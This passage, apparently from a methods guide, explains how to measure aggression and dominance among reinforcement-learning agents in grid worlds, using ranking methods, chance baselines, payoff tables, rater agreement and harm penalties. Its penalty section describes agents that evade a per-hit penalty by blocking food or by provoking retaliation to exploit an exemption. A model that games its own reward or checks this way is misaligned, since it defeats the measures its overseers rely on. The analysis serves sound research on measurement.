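| Weighted losses | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| **David's score** | **0.50** | **−0.75** | **0.25** | **0** |

C hit A once and A hit C once, yet C scores above zero, because its only opponent has more wins than losses.

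D's score of zero ranks it third, above B, though D has neither hit anyone nor been hit. Pairs with no hits between them, here four of the six, add nothing to the sums. An agent that never met most of the others will therefore tend to score near zero, and a reader may mistake it for a mid-ranked one. An alternative is to average an agent's shares over only the opponents it has exchanged hits with. This gives A 0.625, C 0.5 and B 0.25, and leaves D without a score, which describes the log more fairly.

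Six hits are also far too few to rank four agents reliably. If A's last shot, at step 90, had missed C, the scores would be 1.75 for C, 0 for D, −0.5 for A and −1.25 for B. That would move A, the most aggressive agent in the log, from first place to third. Sánchez-Tójar, Schroeder and Farine (2018), in *A practical guide for inferring reliable dominance hierarchies and estimating their uncertainty*, recommend at least 10 interactions per individual when a hierarchy is steep, and ideally 20. Four agents would therefore need 40 to 80 hits. A simulator can usually produce these easily by running more episodes, provided that the policies stay fixed throughout.

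### Elo rating

David's score ignores the order of events. Methods Blog gives the example of two baboons that each beat the other 20 times. If one won the first 20 encounters and the other won the next 20, they aren't equals, because the second has overthrown the first.

Elo rating, which comes from chess, keeps track of such changes. Every individual starts with the same number of points, and the loser of each encounter gives some to the winner. An upset moves more points than an expected result. In the version described by Neumann, Duboscq and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing dominance hierarchies*, individuals start at 1,000, and the winner gains $100(1 - e)$ points, where $e$ was its expected chance of winning. Chess commonly uses

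$$e = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{loser}} - R_{\text{winner}})/400}}$$

where $R$ is the rating before the encounter. Applied to the invented log, this gives the following ratings.

| Step | Hit | Points moved | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A hits B | 50 | 1,050 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | A hits B | 36 | 1,086 | 914 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 33 | C hits A | 62 | 1,024 | 914 | 1,062 | 1,000 |
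| 45 | B hits A | 65 | 959 | 979 | 1,062 | 1,000 |
| 60 | A hits B | 53 | 1,012 | 926 | 1,062 | 1,000 |
| 90 | A hits C | 57 | 1,069 | 926 | 1,005 | 1,000 |

The final order is the same as with David's score, but A drops from first to last and then returns to first. Neumann and colleagues treat ratings based on fewer than nine interactions as provisional. A has six interactions, B four, C two and D none, so all four ratings are provisional by this standard.

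Elo rating suits a population that is still learning or that newcomers are joining. Neumann and colleagues describe a male macaque that moved into a new group and reached the top rating after 13 days and eight observed interactions. A standard matrix-based method needed 45 days of data. Once training has finished and the policies are fixed, the order of the hits is mostly chance, so a rating that depends on it adds noise. Averaging the ratings over many random orderings of the same hits removes most of that noise.

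A ranking also depends on which behaviour counts as winning. Smit (2024), in *Hierarchies inferred from different agonistic behaviours are not always comparable*, argues that researchers have focused heavily on ranking techniques and may overlook the kind of interaction used as input. In a beam world, a ranking by hits could differ from a ranking by which agent gives way at a tree.

Once agents are ranked, their attacks can be compared with the ranks of their targets. *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (2018) found that in 133 animal groups, or 77 percent of those studied, individuals broadly directed aggression at those ranked below them. In another 38 groups, individuals were more selective, concentrating their attacks on either close competitors just below them or much weaker individuals. The paper calls the second pattern bullying. A's three hits on B, the lowest-ranked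 agent, resemble bullying, but they can't show that A chose B for its low rank, because the same hits gave B that rank. Ranking the agents on one set of episodes and examining their targets in another avoids this circularity.

### The Chicken Coop experiment

In a dominance relationship, one agent regularly acts aggressively towards another, which yields. The invented log records hits but no yielding. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied a much simpler world in which yielding is one of two available actions.

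In each episode of the game Chicken Coop, the program pairs the agents at random, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. The game has no map, food or beam. An agent sees only which opponent it has, and then plays hawk (fight) or dove (yield).

| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

If the opponent plays hawk with probability $q$, hawk earns $5 - 15q$ on average and dove earns $-2q$, so hawk is better only when $q$ is below 5/13, or about 38 percent. Suppose that early in training agent 1 plays hawk against agent 2 on 45 percent of rounds, while agent 2 does so on 35 percent. Agent 1 then earns more by playing hawk and agent 2 by playing dove, so the gap between them widens as they learn.

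Once the pair has settled into one agent dominating the other, they earn a total of 3 points a round (5 − 2), compared with 0 for two doves and −20 for two hawks. This is the highest total the pair can earn, though the subordinate loses 2 points each round. The payoffs fail the condition 2R > T + S, so the game isn't a social dilemma as Leibo and colleagues define the term.

Rachum and colleagues define aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which an agent plays hawk. Rapport, despite its friendly name, is the difference between two agents' aggressiveness in the rounds they play against each other:

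$$\text{rapport}_{ij} = |g_i - g_j|$$

A rapport above 0.55 counts as a dominance relationship. If one agent plays hawk in 80 percent of its rounds against another, and the other plays hawk in 20 percent, their rapport is 0.6 and the first agent is dominant. If both play hawk in 90 percent, they fight in most rounds but their rapport is 0. The threshold is too high for a beam world, where agents fire on only a small fraction of steps. In the invented log, A lands three times as many hits as B, but their hit rates differ by only 0.035.

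Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations of six agents. Each agent had its own neural network, learned with a standard algorithm, and met only members of its own population. In the sample populations they examined closely, every pair developed a dominance relationship. The agents' overall aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced levels, because an agent that dominates three of its five opponents plays hawk about three-fifths of the time.

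Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are $2^{15}$ = 32,768 possible hierarchies. The 300 populations produced 248 different ones, and none appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as agent A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A. The other 231 were linear, meaning that the agents can be ranked so that each dominates all those below it.

Only 720 of the 32,768 possible hierarchies are linear, about 2 percent, so if each pair's relationship had formed independently of the others, nearly all populations would have had cycles. Something must have linked an agent's behaviour towards one opponent with its behaviour towards the others. But chance alone seems to have decided which agent came out on top. If each cyclic hierarchy appeared once, the remaining 283 populations had 231 different linear hierarchies among them, and picking 283 times at random from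 the 720 would give about 234 different ones. A high rank in Chicken Coop therefore reflects how training happened to go, since nothing made the agents different at the start.

### Blurred identities and untrained agents

To test whether hierarchies depend on recognising opponents, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's identity with a random one. They trained ten populations at each of eleven levels of accuracy, from always random to always correct. Rapport rose with accuracy. Because the experimenters set the accuracy, this is good evidence that recognition strengthens dominance relationships. High rapport alone doesn't prove recognition, though, since an agent that plays hawk against everyone will also have high rapport with one that always plays dove.

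They also tested whether trained agents could pass a hierarchy on. They took up to four agents from a trained population, filled the other places with untrained agents, and trained the newcomers. Among pairs of newcomers, they counted how many had the same dominant member as the corresponding pair in the original population. Half would match by chance. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80 percent of pairs matched.

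Experienced agents cannot tell two newcomers how to treat each other, but they can influence how each one behaves. An experienced agent from the middle of the old ranking plays hawk against newcomers in the places below it, which learn to yield, and dove against those in the places above it, which learn to fight. If these habits carry over when two newcomers meet, the one in the higher place will usually win. In a linear hierarchy with two experienced agents chosen at random, at least one of them ranks between the two newcomers in half of the newcomer pairs on average. If the old ranking held in all of those pairs and half of the rest, it would hold in 75 percent overall, close to what Rachum and colleagues found. The result fits agents that learn a general readiness to fight or yield and apply it to everyone. This would also explain why so few hierarchies had cycles, but the paper does not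 test it directly.

### Comparisons with hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compare their results with two sets of animal data. The first came from 14 groups of four hens, observed for two days. In both hens and agents, aggressiveness falls steadily from the top rank to the bottom. This is weak evidence of a shared process, because researchers infer the ranks from aggression. The plot also includes only the agent populations with linear hierarchies, where even spacing follows from arithmetic.

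The second set came from 20 groups of 12 male mice, observed for 22 days. In both the mice and 30 populations of 12 agents, cycles involved the top and bottom ranks least often. But cycles placed at random would give a similar pattern, because the ends of a ranking have fewer chances to be in a cycle. A three-way cycle in a group of 12 can occupy ten positions (ranks 1–3, 2–4 and so on), of which one includes the top rank and three include the fifth. Rachum and colleagues also chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice.

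DomWorld, an older model, shows how little a resemblance can prove about its cause. Its agents move around and fight when they come close, following fixed rules rather than maximising a reward. Each has a dominance score, and an agent with a score of 6 has a 60 percent chance of beating one with a score of 4. The winner's score then rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was an upset. This works much like an Elo rating, except that the scores determine the chances of winning as well as reflecting past results. The model also builds in the winner-loser effect, in which winning makes further wins more likely and losing makes further losses more likely.

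*Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) compared the DomWorld model with 14 groups of four hens. The researchers raised one setting, the intensity of aggression, until the model's hierarchies were as linear as the hens'.

| | DomWorld | Hens |
|---|---|---|
| Fully linear states | 98% | About 98% |
| Fights in a run of attacks by one agent on the same target | 52% | 49% |
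| Longest such run | 17 | About 120 |
| Fights that reverse a pair's previous result | 4% | 2% |
| Share of those reversals in the first 60 fights | 9% | 51% |

The first row matches because van Haeringen and Hemelrijk tuned the model to it. The second is a real success. The third and fifth are clear failures, which they attribute partly to the hens' cage, where a loser has nowhere to flee. So fixed rules and reward learning can both produce hierarchies that resemble those of hens. This shows that a simple process can produce the pattern, but it doesn't identify the process hens use. Details such as the length of attack runs are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

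SocDom, which Olof Leimar published in 2021, lies between the two. According to Rachum and colleagues, its agents learn from rewards but without neural networks, and it adds simulated evolution to reproduce animal behaviour closely. A related model, in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, assumes that individuals generalise from past opponents to new ones. When its survivors met new opponents of equal strength, those from the top ranks showed winner effects and those from lower ranks showed stronger loser effects. This makes it more plausible that generalisation also kept the Chicken Coop hierarchies linear.

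Some recent studies of hierarchy among artificial agents measure influence instead of harm. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) treats a group as hierarchical when influence flows mostly in one direction. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) calculates how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly, and calls an agent a leader when others respond to it more than it responds to them. This calculation could help a researcher detect yielding, which a log of hits leaves out. But an agent fleeing a bully and an agent following a helpful guide both respond strongly to another agent, so the researcher would also need the actor-by-target matrix to tell them apart.

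## Checking that a score measures aggression

Every rate, matrix and ranking described so far is based on a count of harmful actions. That count may be high because agents act at random, or low because they can't aim, and in either case it is a poor measure of aggression. Researchers can test for most of these errors, some from the log alone and others with new runs or human raters.

### Shots fired by chance

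An agent may fire its beam only because it picked that action at random. For the Gathering agents that Leibo and colleagues trained, exploration alone still produced shots on 1.25 percent of steps at the end of training, or about 12 in a 1,000-step episode. An agent that has learned no use for the beam will fire between 6 and 20 times in roughly 19 episodes out of 20. An episode with 40 shots is therefore evidence of aggression, but 18 shots could easily be due to chance.

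A score fails this check if it is no higher than the chance rate. If the agents in the invented log explored in the same way, three of the four would fail.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active steps | 80 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Shots expected by chance | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Shots fired | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Random exploration alone would make A fire five or more shots only about 0.3 percent of the time, so A has probably learned to fire. B, C and D fired about as often as they would from exploration alone. B's hit on A at step 45, which counted as retaliation under the longer windows, could easily have been a random shot.

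The chance rate also changes during training. An agent that picks all its actions at random, as the Gathering agents did at first, fires about 125 times in 1,000 steps. Its beam use can fall tenfold as exploration declines, without any learned restraint, so falling curves are hard to interpret. In the apple game used in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, the number of zaps approached zero during training under all but two of the learning methods. In Clean Up, where zaps also fell, agents used the cleaning action less too, settling at about 200 times per run. If agents gradually dropped actions they had first tried at random, that would explain both declines. The increases in beam use during training in Gathering are better evidence of learning, because declining exploration pushes the rate down.

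A learned policy may fire idle shots while waiting for apples to regrow, and comparing the score with the exploration rate doesn't detect them. A stricter baseline is a second group of agents trained in the same world with a beam that does nothing, which Perolat and colleagues used as a control. If both groups fire equally often, the score is measuring idle shots.

### What aggression does to the payoffs

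An agent may fire far more often than chance predicts and still gain nothing from it. Empirical game-theoretic analysis tests the consequences of such behaviour by playing trained policies against each other. The researcher treats each style of play as a single choice, then estimates the payoff of each combination of styles by simulation (*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, 2025).

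Leibo and colleagues used two styles, cooperative and defecting, and filled in the payoff table as follows:

1. Draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for each of the two players.
2. Match these policies against each other for an episode.
3. Enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
4. Repeat with newly drawn policies until the averages settle.

If $V_1^{x,y}$ is the first player's average long-run reward when it uses policy $x$ and its opponent uses policy $y$, the four payoffs are

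$$R = V_1^{C,C}, \quad P = V_1^{D,D}, \quad S = V_1^{C,D}, \quad T = V_1^{D,C}$$

Suppose the averages in an invented game come out at R = 40, P = 25, S = 10 and T = 55. They satisfy all the conditions for a social dilemma:

- R > P, since 40 > 25.
- R > S, since 40 > 10.
- 2R > T + S, since 80 > 65.
- T > R, since 55 > 40, so there is greed.
- P > S, since 25 > 10, so there is also fear.

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when it has both greed and fear. Policies with high beam use then gain at the expense of peaceful ones, but all policies do worse when they all fire. Changing one or two of the numbers gives an example that fails the check.

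| Change to the invented payoffs | Condition that fails | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| P rises to 45 | R > P | Two fighting agents do better than two peaceful ones |
| T rises to 75 | 2R > T + S | One agent exploiting another beats peace in total reward |
| T falls to 38 and P to 8 | Greed and fear | Firing never benefits the shooter |

In the last row, firing harms the other agent but doesn't profit the one that fires. A peaceful agent earns 40 against another peaceful agent but only 10 against one that fires. A researcher could fairly call firing harmful here, but would need some explanation other than profit for why the agents learned it.

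The result also depends on how the researcher sorts the policies. If they use the two aggressiveness thresholds in Leibo and colleagues' definition, the lower one has to allow for exploration. With a lower threshold of 0.01 shots per step, an agent that explores on one step in ten could never count as cooperative on average, because its random shots alone come to 0.0125 per step. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.05, A in the invented log would count as defecting, and B, C and D as cooperative.

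In their experiment, however, Leibo and colleagues sorted the policies by the apple supply and removal time used in training, not by thresholds. This is a reasonable shortcut because beam use did differ between these conditions, but the policies may differ in other ways too. An agent trained with few apples may be better at finding them, which would raise T even if its beam did nothing. Replaying the same pairs with the beam disabled would test this. If T stays above R, something other than tagging explains the advantage.

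Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, later used the same method in a grid-world Stag Hunt, and their results show how loosely a training condition can describe a policy. Two agents move around a grid of 5 by 5 cells that contains a stag and two plants. Reaching the stag together earns each agent 25 points, reaching it alone costs 1, and reaching a plant earns 2. An episode ends once both agents have received one of these rewards. The policies in the cooperative set had first trained in a version where plants were worth nothing. In the most random of the three variants analysed, the payoffs averaged over 5,000 episodes were:

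| | Second agent cooperative | Second agent defecting |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperative | 8.38, 8.37 | 0.42, 1.87 |
| First agent defecting | 1.96, 0.33 | 1.95, 1.87 |

These meet the conditions for a Stag Hunt, with fear but no greed. But an agent can only receive 25, 2 or −1 in an episode, so an average of about 8.4 means two "cooperative" agents caught the stag together in only about a third of episodes. A threshold on how often agents hunt together might have excluded many of these policies from both sets.

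An algorithm can also find the categories. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that records untrained agents playing, groups similar stretches of play into clusters, and learns a cooperative and a defecting policy from them. Researchers then don't have to pick a threshold by hand, but they still have to check that the clusters differ in harm. The method may work less well for beams, since untrained agents rarely aim.

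### Restraint or inability

A low aggression score is ambiguous, because an agent that can't aim and an agent that chooses not to fire produce similar logs. Leibo and colleagues came across this problem when they varied the agents. They ran the same experiments in Gathering and a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase prey. Each wolf near a capture gets a reward, which is larger if both are there, so the selfish behaviour in Wolfpack is to hunt alone.

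| Change to the agents | Beam use in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | Rose | Fell |
| Less discounting of future rewards | Rose | Rose |
| Larger memory of past experience | Fell | Fell |

Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of network size in Gathering by arguing that aiming is hard to learn. A similar explanation applies to Wolfpack, where cooperation is the harder behaviour because the wolves have to coordinate. If larger networks just made agents more selfish, lone captures in Wolfpack should have risen too. Hit rates as well as beam use would strengthen the explanation, since an agent with a small network can fire as easily as one with a large network but has more trouble hitting anything.

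The discount result has more to do with incentives than skill, since the benefit of tagging comes late.

The memory result indicates that a single agent's aggression score may depend partly on its opponents. The larger memory held a million past steps instead of 100,000, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that it helped agents to dodge more than it helped them to aim. If so, agents used the beam less because their targets got better at dodging. Comparing two agents' scores is therefore fair only if both face the same opponents.

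To distinguish restraint from inability, a researcher can train the agents for a while with points for each hit, then continue training in the ordinary game without those points. If the agents go back to picking apples, that is some evidence of restraint, or at least that they find aggression unprofitable. If they now fire much more than before, they probably scored low because they had never learned to aim.

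Yasir and colleagues did the equivalent for cooperation. In three of their eight variants, agents almost always gathered plants instead of hunting together. The researchers trained agents in those variants for 500 rounds with no reward for plants, then for 500 more in the original game. These agents earned much more than plants alone could give. Agents had therefore been capable of hunting together, but ordinary training had not led them to do it, even with extra training and a search over learning settings.

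Comparing attempted zaps with hits takes less work. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* reports both as totals over training, averaged over five runs. It uses a small two-player version of Clean Up, where a zap works only if the other agent is within two cells. One version of its agent switches between a cooperative and a hostile policy, depending on how its opponent behaves.

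| | Playing a copy of itself | Cooperative version against a standard agent | Switching version against a standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted zaps | 11,000 ± 1,700 | 31,000 ± 18,000 | 60,000 ± 29,000 |
| Successful zaps | 3,300 ± 600 | 6,000 ± 5,000 | 12,000 ± 5,000 |
| Share that succeeded | 30% | 19% | 20% |

The switching version attempted more than five times as many zaps as in self-play, but landed less than four times as many. Its aim may have been worse, or the standard agent may have kept its distance. Counting only successful zaps would have understated the increase in how often the agent tried to attack.

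### Whether people would call it an attack

"Aggression" is an ordinary word, so it is fair to ask whether people watching an episode would use it. A researcher can show clips to two people, have each mark every clip as an attack or not, and compare their answers. The share of clips on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because two people who guess will agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

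$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person labels a clip "attack". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people label 100 invented clips.

| | Second person: attack | Second person: not an attack |
|---|---|---|
| First person: attack | 40 | 10 |
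| First person: not an attack | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 clips, so $p_o$ is 0.8. Each labels half the clips as attacks, so by chance they would both say "attack" on a quarter of the clips and both say "not an attack" on another quarter, which makes $p_e$ 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Attacks are usually much rarer than this. If the two people agreed on 2 attacks and 94 non-attacks, and each labelled a different 2 of the other 4 clips as attacks, they would agree on 96 percent of clips, but kappa would be only 0.48. Nearly all of their agreement would be on clips without an attack.

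Two annotators can agree on almost every clip and still have a low kappa when one label is rare. In *Depth-Weighted Detection of Behaviours of Risk in People with Dementia using Cameras* (2024), two research assistants marked physical agitation in video recordings and agreed 99 percent of the time, but their kappa was 0.48. The two annotators in *ChildGaze* (2026), who judged whether children were collaborating, agreed on only 93 percent of cases but had a kappa of 0.86, because about half the cases were collaborative. *SpecEval* (2025) also attributes its low kappas to one label being far more common than the other. Clips picked at random from a grid world will mostly show agents eating apples, so it is better to pick clips around shots and to report the full table of the annotators' labels as well as kappa.

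No study appears to have asked people which beam hits in a grid world are attacks and reported how well they agreed. The closest is probably *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), in which 21 people watched an agent in a small apple world where each agent owned an orchard, and judged whether it behaved respectfully in 50 recorded runs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was 0.336. Participants relied on 12 different features between them. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and three used seven features each.

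Blair and colleagues interpret the disagreement as real differences in what people mean by respect. In support of this, a model trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 48 percent, while models trained on one person's labels averaged 59 percent with far less data. People may find it easier to agree on what counts as an attack than on what counts as respect, but they could well disagree about whether an agent that fires near a contested tree is attacking.

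Other studies collect people's impressions without testing whether observers agree. In *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem* (2021), 446 people each played one round of a driving game and rated the statement "The agent played aggressively" from 1 to 7. Each person judged only their own game, so nobody could compare two ratings of the same behaviour. Such ratings can still matter. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022) found that people's impressions of learned agents predicted their preferred partners better than the agents' performance did. *COMBAT* (2026) has people count punches and kicks in footage of a fighting game. This measures how much the fighters attack in a game where attacking is the point.

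Two recent studies of language-model agents suggest that human raters are more likely to agree when they label only what a text explicitly states. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), two people marked signs of cooperation and punishment in the written reasoning of simulated traders. They were told to label only what the text explicitly stated, and they reached a kappa of 0.79 on cooperation. An automated judge found every case of punishment that either of them found. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), people checked automated scores for persuasion, deception and coercion in conversations between agents. Fifty-three conversations had two human raters, whose kappas with each other were only 0.27 and 0.14 on the two parts of the task. Some of the raters' disagreement with the scorer came from how they understood the questions. For example, the scorer counted changes to a proposal at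 any point, while the raters stopped counting once the other agent had rejected it.

Most grid-world agents produce no written reasoning, so raters can judge only their movements and beams. Raters will probably agree more on a specific question, such as whether the target had fired first, than on whether the agent was being aggressive. But high agreement on a specific question shows only that people can apply the rule, not that the rule captures aggression, a problem psychologists have argued over for decades.

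### The dispute over laboratory measures of human aggression

In a common laboratory task, participants think they are racing another person to react to a signal, though usually there is no other person. Before each round they choose how loud a noise the loser will hear, and researchers treat louder choices as more aggressive. McCarthy and Elson review the arguments over this and similar tasks.

Critics doubt that participants are trying to hurt anyone. Ferguson and Rueda argued in 2009 that participants can easily tell the noise is harmless, however loud they set it. Tedeschi and Quigley had earlier objected that participants have too few other ways to respond. The task is also a contest, so it may measure competitiveness instead of aggression.

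Defenders, including Anderson and Bushman in 1997, reply that a task measures aggression if researchers set it up so that participants think the shock or noise will harm the other person. Anderson and Bushman accepted that such tasks look little like a punch, but were more willing than the critics to generalise from them. Researchers can gather evidence for this view by asking participants afterwards why they chose as they did. In a similar task that uses ice water, researchers can have participants put their own hand in first, so that participants know it is unpleasant.

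McCarthy and Elson agree with parts of both cases. They accept that mild discomfort is a kind of harm and that people generally want to avoid it. But they think it is unsettled whether some of the tasks measure competitiveness rather than aggression, and they want validation studies before anyone draws conclusions about serious violence.

In grid worlds, harmlessness is a less serious objection than competitiveness, because the log records what each hit took from its target. In Gathering, the only benefit of tagging is more apples, so beam use could be described as a measure of competition by harmful means. A researcher can test how much of it is competition by giving the target a separate food supply that the shooter can't reach, so that removing the target frees no apples. If agents trained in this version fire only at the chance rate, competition explains the shooting above that rate in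 the original game. Like robbery, that shooting could still count as aggression under Anderson and Bushman's definition.

Critics of the noise task object that researchers have calculated aggression scores from it in many different ways, with little evidence that any one is better. Grid-world researchers can likewise choose between attempts, hits, totals and several kinds of rate. McCarthy and Elson recommend using standard scores, publicly registering the analysis before collecting data, and sharing the data. In a simulator, that would mean fixing the score, thresholds and time windows before training, and publishing the event log so that others can try different settings.

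### How many independent results there are

Suppose a researcher trains five populations of ten agents and has a score for each agent. That is 50 scores, but not 50 independent results, because agents that train together shape one another. If one agent in a population learns to fire early, the other nine learn to live with it. The independent unit is therefore the population. If $n$ populations contain $m$ agents each, and scores within a population have a correlation of $\rho$, the average score is about as reliable as one from this many independent agents:

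$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With five populations of ten agents, a correlation of 0.5 between agents in the same population leaves the equivalent of about nine independent agents, and a correlation of 1 leaves five. The simplest solution is to calculate one number for each population, such as its average beam use, and analyse those numbers. To compare agents within a population, such as a hub and its neighbours, the researcher can calculate the difference between them in each population and analyse those differences.

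*Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) compared 100 trials of a single agent with 50 trials of two agents that shared experience. It counted each of the two agents as a sample, which also gave 100 samples. Because the two agents learned from each other's experience, their 100 samples probably contained less independent information than the 100 single-agent trials.

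Running more episodes with the same trained policies gives a more precise score for those policies, but does not show what another training run would have produced. Runs differ in their random seed, the number that determines the agents' starting networks and random choices. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents can behave very differently from one seed to another even with the same algorithm and environment. Suppose five runs give 12, 14, 13, 60 and 61 shots per 1,000 steps. The average is 32, which is not close to the result of any run. Plotting each run separately shows that the agents fired at the chance rate in three runs and became aggressive in the other two.

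The same work distinguishes a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the average is, from a tolerance interval, which shows the range in which most individual runs should fall. For the five invented runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0 to 64, so the average is very uncertain. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular trained agent might turn out aggressive needs the tolerance interval, or at least the individual results.

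Researchers often use five runs. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) found that researchers using a popular combat game had moved from 10 or 20 runs to about five, and argued for 10. Under the usual assumptions, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side of the average with five runs, 0.72 with 10 and 0.37 with 30. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) ran each of two methods 30 times in a chasing game, then played all 60 agents against one another for 100 episodes per pairing, so that no result depended on a lucky pairing with one partner.

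*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* reports counts of successful zaps over five runs. If its ± figures are standard deviations across those runs, the confidence interval for the switching version is about 5,800 to 18,200, clearly above the 3,300 in self-play. The interval for the cooperative version is roughly 0 to 12,200, which includes 3,300. The increase is therefore well supported for the switching version, which has a hostile policy, but more runs are needed to test whether merely mixing agents trained by different methods makes play more hostile.

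## Using the measures in training

Researchers can also use a measure in training, so that agents learn to change the behaviour it counts. They may reduce an agent's reward for each hit, include other agents' losses in its reward, train it on what the group punishes, or give group scores to a language model that writes the agents' policies. After such training, a low hit count is weaker evidence of peace, because agents can often lower the count without doing less harm. It also matters whether agents can still defend themselves and whether the group's total reward rises or falls.

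### A penalty for each hit

The most direct method subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each hit. With $R_i$ for an agent's total reward and $h_i$ for the hits it lands, the agent learns to maximise

$$R_i - \lambda h_i$$

Suppose that tagging a rival in a game gains the shooter 3 apples but loses it 1 apple in the time spent tagging. The net gain is 2 apples, so any penalty above 2 apples per tag removes the motive to tag.

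This assumes that every shot hits. If only half do, each tag takes two shots on average and the agent loses 2 apples' worth of time, so the tag gains it 1 apple and a penalty of 1.5 is enough. Once the agents learn to aim, a tag gains 2 apples again and the same penalty no longer deters them. The penalty must also be larger when food is scarcer, because each tag then gains the agent more. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives a general formula for the smallest penalty that keeps harm below a chosen target. The algebra seems to contain an error, since solving the paper's own bound gives a smaller penalty whenever the target is below 1. The penalty from the published formula would then be sufficient but larger than necessary.

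A penalty affects only the harm recorded in the log. Suppose the agent could instead stand in the only entrance to the trees, gaining 2.5 apples and also losing 1 through lost time.

| Action | Value without a penalty | Value with a penalty of 2.5 per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Tag the rival | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Block the entrance | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Leave the rival alone | 0 | 0 |

Penalising an agent for tagging its rival can lead it to block the entrance to the food instead. Its hit count then falls to zero, although the rival still can't reach the food. The agent might also strip a tree before the rival arrives. Comparing the rival's harvest before and after the penalty is added would reveal the problem. A penalty based on the rival's lost apples would cover blocking as well, but it would also penalise an agent for reaching an apple first.

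A flat penalty also penalises self-defence. In the invented log, with a penalty of 2.5 per hit, A would lose 10 points for its four hits, and B would lose 2.5 for its one hit on A, which came after A had hit it twice. Exempting retaliation helps B but also gives A a loophole. A's hit on B at step 60 counts as retaliation under the 20-step window, so A could learn to provoke B, wait for it to hit back, and then attack without a penalty.

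*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) tests a penalty for harm in a grid world where a learning robot lives with a cat that moves at random. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. Harm to the robot ends the episode, while a harmed cat leaves the grid. The robot earns 1 point for each step it survives, up to 500, and the cat is the only danger, so a robot that seeks only this reward benefits from harming it. A penalty of 100 points each time the robot harmed the cat reduced the average number of harms over five runs. Ignoring discounting, harming the cat would still have increased the robot's total reward whenever it extended the robot's life by more than 100 steps.

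Penalties can also discourage useful behaviour. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents grant favours that may harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the paper concludes that the penalty made cooperation safer partly by reducing it.

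Granting fewer favours seems to account for the smaller part of the effect. If both figures describe the same requests, harmful favours fell from 34 to 17 percent of requests (0.775 × 0.439 and 0.705 × 0.241), and granting fewer favours would explain only about 3 points of that 17-point fall. The paper also tested automatic reports of the errors a favour had caused, and suggests that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

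### Making another agent's loss count

A researcher who sets a fixed penalty has to know in advance which events are harmful. Bussmann and colleagues also tried a method that estimates the harm by asking how the robot would fare in the cat's place. It builds on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. After each step, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the robot and the cat have swapped positions, and values that state with the robot's own estimates. A second network, which chooses the robot's actions, learns from a weighted average:

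$$y = \sigma\, y_{\text{self}} + (1-\sigma)\, y_{\text{swap}}$$

Here $y_{\text{self}}$ is the value of the robot's real situation, $y_{\text{swap}}$ the value with positions swapped, and σ the robot's selfishness. At σ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning.

In an invented example, moving above the cat, ready to harm it, is worth 80 to the robot but 10 if the two swap positions. Keeping away is worth 60 either way. A fully selfish robot (σ = 1) moves above the cat. At σ = 0.5 that move is worth 45, so the robot keeps away, as it does whenever σ is below about 0.71.

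In the experiment, less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also survived for fewer steps and learned more slowly, although they eventually learned to survive without harming it. The robot had to protect itself by avoiding the cat. This may work against an animal that moves at random but not against an agent that hunts the robot. The cat earns no reward, so the experiment can't show whether the pair did better in total.

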